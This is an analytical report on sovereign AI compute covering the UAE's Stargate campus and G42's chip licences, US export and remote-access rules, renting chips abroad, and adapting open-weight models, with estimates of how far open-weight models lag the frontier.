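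Meanwhile, the host has to build the data centres. G42 is responsible for the campus, and its first large project there is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster developed with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI promised the first 200 megawatts for 2026. The buildings, power supply and chips all have to be ready at about the same time, because advanced chips left in storage lose value as newer ones come out.

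### Hosting chips and controlling them

Hosting a data centre doesn't let a state decide what runs there. The computing power on the Abu Dhabi campus is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Hyperscalers are the companies with the largest cloud businesses, such as Amazon and Microsoft. The department expects them to use the campus to serve nearly half of the world's population, who live within 3,200 kilometres of it. Under the draft terms, the UAE would have hosted 500,000 new chips a year, with an Emirati company controlling at most 100,000 of them.

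Even chips that G42 owns may run someone else's software. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips at the site and OpenAI as the user. If an Emirati health ministry sent patient records to an OpenAI model there, OpenAI would still hold the weights, set the filters and be able to close the ministry's account. The records would stay in the country, which may be what the ministry needs, but otherwise the arrangement would be the same as using a model hosted abroad.

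Local hosting would not have protected the UAE from the June 2026 order against Fable 5. The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, so Emiratis would have been barred from using even a copy running in Abu Dhabi.

A supplier can't take back an installed chip as easily as it can close an account. If OpenAI left, G42 would keep the hardware and could run an open-weight model. The US government could stop further deliveries, which would hurt G42 more each year as the installed chips aged.

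### A year of waiting for licences

Little happened for months after the announcement. In October 2025, the United States approved chip exports to American companies in the UAE after the Emiratis agreed to reciprocal investments. G42's licences were still pending, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, even though the company had designed its security measures to meet licence conditions.

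The first approval for G42 came in November. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a top model in Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish these requirements, and in January the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, complained that there was no delivery timetable either.

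G42 said in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports* that a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment would govern the chips, following Commerce Department guidelines. In April 2026, the State Department acknowledged that this system was operating and tied further chip access to "demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

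In May 2026, a year after Trump's visit, the UAE's ambassador in Washington confirmed that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived, without saying how many. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) attributes the delay to disputes within the administration, pressure on the UAE to deliver its investments, and worries about G42's reported ties to the Chinese company Huawei. It also reports that before the November approvals, Sheikh Tahnoon paid about $500 million for part of a cryptocurrency company that relatives of Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff had set up. The article doesn't show that the purchase influenced the approvals, but it says political scrutiny of the deals is likely to grow, which is a risk for a buyer that needs chips for many years.

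### What the July 2026 rule grants

On 10 July 2026, the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a more trusted category under its export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for US military operations. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) links the change to the UAE's growing role in US strategy towards Iran.

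The export rules sort countries into groups. The UAE had been in D:3 and D:4, which mark concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles. The new rule moved it from both groups to A:5, alongside close American allies. Countries in A:5 can normally import many sensitive goods, including some military items, under a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization.

BIS currently enforces its licence requirement for the most advanced chips mainly against countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Removing the UAE from D:4 without any other change would have lifted that requirement for the whole country, which was more than the department wanted. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, therefore keeps the requirement for the UAE but exempts the recipients on a new list, Supplement No. 8.

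| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No licence | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No licence | Includes their subsidiaries |
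| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Licence | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Everyone else | Licence | Can apply to join the list, with a decision due within 30 days |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) warns exporters that checking the purchaser alone is not enough. An Emirati bank that wanted its own cluster would still need a licence, unlike a French bank. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) therefore concludes that the rules do not generally ease controls on advanced chips.

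G42's place on the list is the most precarious. The rule's introduction gives it and Core42 until 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, to "become U.S. companies" or apply again. But under the regulation itself, their authorisation ends automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so becoming US companies may not be enough without a further decision by BIS. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule doesn't define what becoming a US company means. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. If that happens, the UAE will have obtained its chips partly by giving up majority ownership of the company meant to hold them.

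Just Security interprets the rule as giving the Emirati government and G42 almost unrestricted access to chips, without the security conditions on earlier shipments. For G42, this is largely right until April. BIS cannot attach licence conditions to shipments that need no licence, and the rule does not limit how many chips G42 may buy or require it to keep its compliance system. G42 now has a reason to buy as many chips as it can before the deadline.

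The article overstates how much the rule changes. Most Emirati companies still need a licence. The article says G42 can now use the chips to build huge data centres at home and abroad, but the exemption covers only chips in the UAE. The rule also doesn't mention the conditions on chips G42 had already received, so it gives no reason to think those conditions have lapsed.

The concern about China is harder to dismiss. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that exporters still need a licence to send the chips to a company headquartered in China, even if it operates in the UAE. They also need one if they know that someone will use the chips to train a model for a Chinese company and that the model is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. These controls don't cover a Chinese company that rents the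 chips from abroad to train an ordinary commercial model. The requirement to list every end user might, but it's unclear from the rule whether a remote customer counts as one.

For now, much of the protection depends on what G42 chooses to do. The company is piloting a "common operating picture", which the UAE Embassy says uses cryptography to track every workload on the cluster and check in real time who is using it. The embassy quotes a US official who calls the system voluntary. After the July rule, G42 promised to maintain "rigorous safeguards", and Core42's chief executive argued that the change would strengthen AI security (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). G42 has a strong incentive to behave well before April, but after that its incentive depends on how much it still wants from Washington.

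### How much computing the chips provide

Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell servers each draw about 140 kilowatts, or roughly 1.9 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 200-megawatt first phase of Stargate UAE can run about 103,000 chips, which fits the figure of 100,000 in The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. The 35,000 chips approved for G42 in November 2025 need about 68 megawatts, or a third of the first phase's capacity. Just Security's estimate that they would fill a 100-megawatt site probably includes power for cooling and other equipment.

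By the same arithmetic, G42's share of the draft deal, 100,000 chips a year, would need 194 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity of Stargate UAE's first phase. The full 500,000 chips a year would need nearly a gigawatt, so five years of deliveries would use almost all of the campus's 5 gigawatts.

Epoch AI projects that the first 200 megawatts will provide the computing power of 253,000 H100s, or about 2.5 H100s for each Blackwell chip. It projects that the full gigawatt will be ready in January 2028, cost $37.9 billion and provide the computing power of about 2 million H100s. This is eight times the computing power for five times the electricity, so Epoch AI assumes that the later buildings will get more efficient chips.

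The 200-megawatt first phase of Stargate UAE could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, which needs about 145,000 H100s for 100 days, in less than two months. G42's 35,000 chips would take about five and a half months. But Grok 4 is no longer at the frontier, and if training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, a frontier run at the end of 2026 is about ten times larger. That run would occupy the entire first phase for more than a year and a half. The full gigawatt in 2028 wouldn't catch up with the frontier either if growth continued at that rate, though growth may well slow.

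Running models takes far less power than training them. The higher estimate for the patent office is about 460 kilowatts for a thousand examiners. Even at that rate, G42's 68 megawatts could serve almost 150,000 such officials. For a country of the UAE's size, the November approval was therefore generous for using AI across the government but small for competing with OpenAI.

### The war and the first 200 megawatts

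War between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March, its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map that purported to show its location. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where US troops are stationed. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again.

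The UAE had planned the campus as a single site of 26 square kilometres. In September, Reuters reported that the campus will probably become a network of data centres across the country. Reuters cited six people familiar with the plans, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Officials are considering air defences, underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Construction of the first phase is expected to continue at its current site, with extra protection. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to final, what it would cost or whether it would cause delays.

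Dispersing the sites makes the campus harder to destroy but probably worse for training. Chips that train one large model have to exchange data constantly, so they work best close together, whereas each site can answer users' questions on its own. The redesign may therefore shift the later phases towards running models rather than training them.

The war also weakens the commercial case for building in the UAE. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre there took about 22 months on average, slightly less than in the United States, according to a model by two contributors to the Just Security article. Building in the UAE becomes less profitable than building in the United States if the model includes a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year. On Epoch AI's cost estimate, the insurance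 alone would be about $190 million a year for the full gigawatt. A government that wants computing power for strategic reasons can accept a lower return, but an American tenant with a choice of locations has less reason to.

The first 200 megawatts were already late by then. In December 2025, The National's *Stargate UAE’s first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported a promise to have them ready between July and September. By June, the target was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). On 17 November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described them as due in 2026. On its page, the UAE Embassy promises 500 megawatts in 2026, a figure none of the other accounts supports.

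Epoch AI's entry, updated on 18 November, lists the site's current computing power as zero and forecasts 200 megawatts in December. But its latest satellite image dates from 16 November 2025, three months before the war. The image shows two unfinished buildings, and Epoch AI estimated their completion date by comparing them with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which was more than a year behind schedule. The zero could be out of date, and the December forecast doesn't account for any effects of the war on the site. Just Security cites satellite images suggesting that work continued despite the fighting. The first phase may open around the turn of the year, but by late November there was no good evidence that it was running.

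### Landlord or developer

Gulf officials hoped to get enough of the best chips for G42 and Humain to train their own frontier models. So far, the UAE has mainly provided land and power, owned some of the chips, and rented most of the capacity to American companies. This arrangement earns the UAE income, keeps the models close to Emirati users, and gives American companies with billions of dollars of equipment in Abu Dhabi a reason to lobby for the country in Washington. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the completed cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models, though those models would belong to companies other than G42.

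G42 could use its own chips for training instead of renting them out, and the UAE has already trained models, though not frontier ones. The July rule removed the legal obstacle for now, but the UAE still needs researchers and the extra computing power that frontier developers use for experiments. Only about 15% of the UAE's AI workforce was educated in the country, according to a report cited by Just Security, compared with nearly 70% in the United States. Depending so heavily on foreign staff will make it harder for the UAE to keep its workforce in a war.

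The Emiratis seem to be adjusting their aims. Their AI minister has described the building programme as a measured expansion, and MGX has put more money into a data centre near Paris for the French developer Mistral. According to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026), OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi in November on energy, investment and public services, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Buying a stake in a frontier developer is quicker than building one, but a minority shareholder can't overrule an American export order.

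Saudi Arabia started from a similar position. Humain received the same approval as G42 in November 2025, had at least some Blackwell chips by December, and reportedly runs some government services on them. The company had announced plans for 600,000 chips over three years, 17 times what Washington approved. More than half of Saudi Arabia's AI workforce was educated in the country, which gives it a more secure supply of skilled workers. But even before the war, Saudi officials had begun to emphasise applications over training new models.

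Humain still intends to build more than 6 gigawatts and says the work is on schedule despite the war, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). It is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, which would pay for about 66 megawatts at the cost per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Stargate UAE. That is roughly enough for the 35,000 chips already approved. At the same rate, all 6 gigawatts would cost more than $220 billion and power about 3 million current chips.

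The July rule did not change Saudi Arabia's position, so Humain still needs licences, subject to any conditions BIS attaches. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE's arrangement to become the template for other Gulf states, and Just Security predicts that Saudi Arabia and Israel will ask for the same treatment. A Saudi version would probably also name particular companies and could set them a deadline. Humain might then have to choose, like G42, between remaining a national company and getting chips without a licence.

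## Renting computing power in another country

In Abu Dhabi, the UAE mostly rents out data centres to foreign AI companies. A state can also rent chips in a foreign data centre, send its own data and software there over the internet, and download the trained model. Because the chips stay abroad, the state needs no import licence, and no data centre or power station of its own. It also ends up with the model's weights, which it would not get by using a model hosted abroad.

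### From rented chips to a finished model

Suppose Kenya wants a large model that works well in Swahili. South Africa is the only African country where the big public cloud companies offer AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, so Kenya would probably rent on another continent. It signs a contract for a set number of chips for a fixed period and gets a login to the servers. Its engineers upload the data and the training software, which splits the work across the chips. Every few hours the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights and the other numbers needed to resume training. When training ends, the engineers download the weights and delete everything else.

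Kenya decides what data the model learns from, which requests it refuses and who may use it. The provider knows who is paying and how many chips are running, but it doesn't have to read the data or test the model. Because the provider owns the machines, it could in principle copy the data and the model, and a government with authority over the provider could order it to do so.

The provider can also cancel the contract partway through. Kenya then loses the rest of its chip time, but it can continue training from the last checkpoint it downloaded if it finds chips elsewhere. No supplier can withdraw weights that are already stored in Nairobi.

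### What $43 million buys

Renting 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, would cost about $43 million at $2 per chip per hour, a price chosen only for illustration. At 40% utilisation, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the cluster would complete about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in that time.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Kenya could therefore train a model with 400 billion parameters on about 13 trillion tokens, most of them in languages other than Swahili, because far less Swahili text exists. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take up 800 gigabytes, which takes about two hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. Running one copy would take about 16 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Kenya could buy these or rent them for about $280,000 a year.

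Grok 4's training run was 16 times larger than this one. If frontier runs have since grown another tenfold, renting the chips for one in late 2026 would cost nearly $7 billion at the same price. Kenya would be using roughly as much compute as frontier runs did in late 2023, though better methods would give it a better model than anyone had then.

A state that wants to rent a large number of advanced chips abroad might not find a seller. For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, a 2024 University of Oxford study, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed ten experts, including three from large cloud companies. They report that some locations have so few advanced chips that only a handful of customers can use them, or only for small models. The companies keep the number of chips at each location highly confidential, so a customer can't look up where 10,000 connected chips are free.

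The $43 million is also enough only if the run works the first time. If Kenya needed experiments in the same proportion as OpenAI, its budget would at least double. Kenya would also need engineers who can keep 10,000 chips working together for three months, and a cloud contract doesn't normally include them.

### When renting was not exporting

US law long treated renting a chip differently from exporting one. BIS advised in 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian data centre could let a Beijing company use an advanced chip remotely without the licence a seller would have needed to ship the same chip to Beijing.

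Chinese companies are the best-documented renters of computing power abroad, although China isn't a recipient state in the sense used here. Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, supplies them with computing power from data centres in South-east Asia (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that a Megaspeed affiliate, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor. A third company, YTL, owned the data centre.

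American and Singaporean authorities are also investigating whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China, which would be smuggling. The allegation remains unproven. Renting Alibaba computing power in Johor would not in itself have required a licence under the 2009 opinion.

A Chinese company could also try to own chips abroad through a subsidiary. From November 2023, BIS required a licence for advanced chips going to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. But in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licensing, leaving it unclear which older requirements still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in guidance that the 2023 requirement still covered overseas subsidiaries.

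By then, hundreds of thousands of chips may have moved through the gap. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) attributes this estimate to one unnamed person in the chip supply chain, quoted by Reuters. Nvidia said that Commerce had already told it about the requirement by letter, which makes the estimate less plausible, at least for Nvidia's direct sales. The guidance let data centres keep using the chips they had, and it didn't restrict renting, because a tenant doesn't buy chips.

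### The bill and the November rule

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for remote access and punish violations. The House passed it in January by 369 votes to 22 (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, 2026). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the American AI policy institute IAPS, criticises the Senate's version for defining cloud services too narrowly. In mid-November the bill had still passed only the House, and lawmakers were trying to add several export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Wen, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, 2026).

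The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), without waiting for the Senate. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, controls chips according to their use rather than classifying rental as an export. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo. These countries include China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or one of the embargoed countries.

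A significant volume is more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. In 90 days, that many chips could do about 0.5% of the computation used to train Grok 4. A Chinese start-up can still rent enough chips to train a small model or adapt a larger one, but not enough to compete at the frontier. The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between them.

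The rule also applies to chips after they are sold. If a Malaysian operator buys chips to serve local banks and later takes on a large Chinese customer, it then needs an American licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Because it applies worldwide, it also covers a Chinese company renting chips in the Emirates to train a commercial model, which the UAE's July exemption left open.

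The rule doesn't seem to cover chips that never leave the United States, since nobody exports them. A Chinese company renting chips in Virginia would therefore seem to fall outside it, which is one reason the bill still matters. The definition of remote access in the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* refers to access by a "foreign person", which would include a Kenyan ministry. BIS would have to write further rules before such a customer needed a licence, and nothing suggests that it plans to. But under the bill, Kenya's freedom to rent would depend on BIS's discretion.

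### What happened to the host

Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion in those countries. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that American-owned companies are exempt if they file monthly reports. The exemption will probably shift new capacity in the region towards American owners.

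On 24 November, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, three of them listed under Malaysia. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* that the Malaysian government told operators not to host the seven, lease them space or provide them with services. If any of the seven also had customers from countries such as Kenya or Vietnam, those customers could lose the chips they rented, so a customer needs to know who else its provider serves.

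A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not fled. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project said that up to half of the future capacity signed for in the region "may not happen". Neither had figures to support their view, and it is too early to tell who is right. If Chinese tenants leave buildings that already have chips in them, other foreign customers may be able to rent space there more cheaply for a while.

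Malaysia had little choice about enforcing the American policy. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that possible consequences include import restrictions and new chip licences. A week before the blacklisting, Malaysia's trade minister said that operators should comply with the new rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

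### Checking who the customer is

These controls work only if cloud companies know their customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that providers verify a customer's identity before renting out large amounts of compute, as banks do before opening an account. The paper also argues against making these checks too burdensome, because easy access to American clouds keeps foreign developers reliant on American technology and gives them less reason to build their own, over which the US would have less oversight.

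The November rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including direct or indirect ownership by anyone in the listed countries. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in the House in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

A simple identity check isn't enough. In the Johor case, YTL could have verified Speedmatrix's identity and still learned nothing about Alibaba. A provider has to ask who will use the chips and trace that company's owners, but a determined customer can put a shell company at each step. Usage records help, because a tenant that claims to run a small online shop has no obvious need for 5,000 chips for three months. A ministry would pass these checks easily, but a company subject to US law would then have a record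 of how much computing the ministry was doing.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

The Oxford researchers have mapped where customers can rent AI chips. They checked cloud companies' websites and customer interfaces and recorded which chips each "cloud region", or cluster of connected data centres, offered. The first census dates from October 2023. The second, in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), added three European providers.

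| | First census | Second census |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| Regions with AI chips in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| Regions with AI chips in China | 27 | 22 |

In the second census, 24 of the 33 countries had chips suitable for training AI models, and the other nine had only chips for running them. The table doesn't reliably show change over time, because the list of providers changed and older chips may have dropped out. The first census found 2017-model chips in Argentina, Chile and Peru, while the second found AI chips in only one South American country, Brazil.

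The maps also age quickly. In October 2023, the researchers found no AI chips for rent in the UAE and only one region in Malaysia that had any, again the 2017 model. Among a slightly different set of six companies, the number of cloud regions grew by 7% in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026). The maps count locations rather than chips, so a region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with 100,000, and they leave out smaller providers such as Megaspeed. The OECD has since adopted the method. Its latest data, described in *AI compute*, are collected automatically and cover individual zones within each region. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges that the method doesn't measure quantity.

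The state that hosts a data centre can inspect the site, apply its own privacy law, cut off the electricity or, as Malaysia did, tell operators whom not to serve. But it can't make a foreign company continue to offer a service or to replace its chips when they wear out.

Ownership is more concentrated than location. American companies run 87 of the 132 regions with AI chips, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Only 26 regions are in the United States, so at least 61 of the American-run ones are abroad. The US government can order these companies to produce data or drop a customer wherever the machines are. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries count as sovereign if that requires domestic companies to run data centres on the country's soil, though the researchers acknowledge that their census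 misses small local providers.

Even those Europeans depend on foreign chips. American companies design more than 95% of the world's AI accelerators, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, and only the United States and China have domestic suppliers. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a national data centre built to escape American clouds only moves the dependence to another layer of American technology. That dependence is weaker, though, because a supplier can close a cloud account more easily than it can take back installed chips.

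Kenya could use these differences when choosing where to rent. Renting from an American cloud in Johor would expose it to decisions by both the Malaysian and American governments. The American government could give orders less directly to a Malaysian-owned provider, but could blacklist it or refuse it more chips. A Chinese cloud with Chinese chips would avoid most American controls, but would give the Chinese government similar power over Kenya's access.

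## Downloading and adapting open-weight models

Kenya could avoid most of that $43 million training bill by starting with an open-weight model, which someone else has already trained and published. But it would still have to find chips to run the model, and open-weight models are usually some months behind the frontier.

### From download to working service

Suppose Kenya wants a Swahili assistant for nurses in rural clinics. Its engineers start with a shortlist of models. Larger models usually give better answers but need more chips, and some licences restrict what users may do. Scores on English exams do little to predict how well a model answers medical questions in Swahili, so the engineers write a few hundred questions with Kenyan doctors and test each candidate on them before choosing one to download.

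The engineers then adapt the model in two stages. They first continue its original training process, now using Swahili text, and mix in English and computer code because a model trained only on new material tends to lose older skills. Then they train it on example conversations that pair a nurse's question with a good answer written by a doctor.

Adapting an open-weight model costs far less than training the original. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, built a version of its national model SEA-LION on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, and AI Singapore trained its version on another 100 billion in South-east Asian languages, according to TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025). At six operations per parameter per token, the extra training takes about 2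 × 10²² operations, or some 13,000 H100-hours, which would cost about $27,000 at $2 an hour. The original training would have cost 360 times as much, nearly $10 million. These sums leave out failed attempts, staff and the work of collecting good local text, which is probably the hardest part for a language with little writing online.

To deploy the assistant, the engineers install the weights on servers and connect the servers to the clinics' software. They also have to build their own filters and monitoring. When a better model appears, they download it and repeat the adaptation. They can reuse the Swahili text, the doctors' answers and the test questions, so these may be worth more to Kenya than any one set of adapted weights.

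### Chips for one copy and chips for a country

A model with one trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in one byte. The newest Nvidia chips that Washington has approved for the Gulf have 288 gigabytes of memory each, so at least four are needed to hold the weights alone. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Its weights would need 11 such chips at one byte per parameter, or six at half a byte. Compressing weights in this way is called quantisation, and it reduces accuracy somewhat.

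A model also needs working memory for each conversation, because it stores intermediate results for every token it has read. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Amazon's Ergo highest among American open-weight models. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters and would leave 52 gigabytes of memory free on four chips. If, for illustration, each token takes 70 kilobytes, a 30,000-token patient file would need 2.1 gigabytes, so the four chips could handle only 24 such files at once.

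Serving a whole country takes far more hardware. If 3 million Kenyans each asked 20 questions a day and got answers of 1,000 tokens, the system would have to generate 60 billion tokens a day, or about 700,000 a second on average. If demand tripled at the busiest hour and each chip generated 1,000 tokens a second, Kenya would need about 2,100 chips. They would draw about 4 megawatts, and a data centre of that size would cost roughly $150 million, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the cost per megawatt at Stargate UAE. That is more than three times the cost of the training run that Kenya avoided by downloading a free model.

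Agents, which work through long tasks on their own, further increase the demand for computing power. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* allowed a model up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated attack on a company network. A chatbot would use that many tokens in 50,000 exchanges, each with a 1,000-token question and a 1,000-token answer. A state that wants agents in its tax office and software teams will need many more chips than one that wants a chatbot.

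A state without enough chips can rent them or pay a company to host the model. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so a ministry that loses one host can move to another without changing models. But either arrangement still exposes the state to the provider and its government, as other rented computing does.

### Measuring the lag

Raschka measures the lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and counting the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since because nobody has released a better open-weight model. The American model Ergo was 177 days behind the closed models,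 so American open-weight models trail Chinese ones by about three months.

Epoch AI instead averages the lag over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient because the open-weight model had to come out ahead in only 5% of Epoch AI's statistical re-estimates. If the open-weight model needed the higher score outright, the lag would be six months.

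Both methods measure the lag backwards from today's open-weight models. *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, contrasts this with a forward-looking lag, the time until an open-weight model matches today's frontier. For example, DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview on several tests in January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview came out. The backward-looking figure is more useful to a ministry choosing a model, because it shows how long ago frontier models reached the same level. A cyber defender wants to know when attackers will be able to download today's best abilities, but that lag can't be measured until an open-weight model has caught up.

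The lag also depends on the task. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 70 short cybersecurity problems and on longer simulated attacks. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) measured GLM-5.2's successor with a cyber version of Epoch AI's index. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (2026), ran nine tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, two of which used non-public questions.

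| Measurement | Abilities tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | General | Best on each day | 4 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
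| CAISI, April 2026 | Five fields, including cyber, software and maths | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

Long tasks probably widen the gap because a model has to keep following a plan and recover from its own mistakes. In the simulated network attack, which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or had lost track of the task. Kimi K3 later reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Outside hacking, open-weight models were also about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

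### Why scores may flatter open-weight models

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. The choice of tests explains most of the difference. On three math competitions, V4 Pro scored within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a partly secret set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 46% and 79%.

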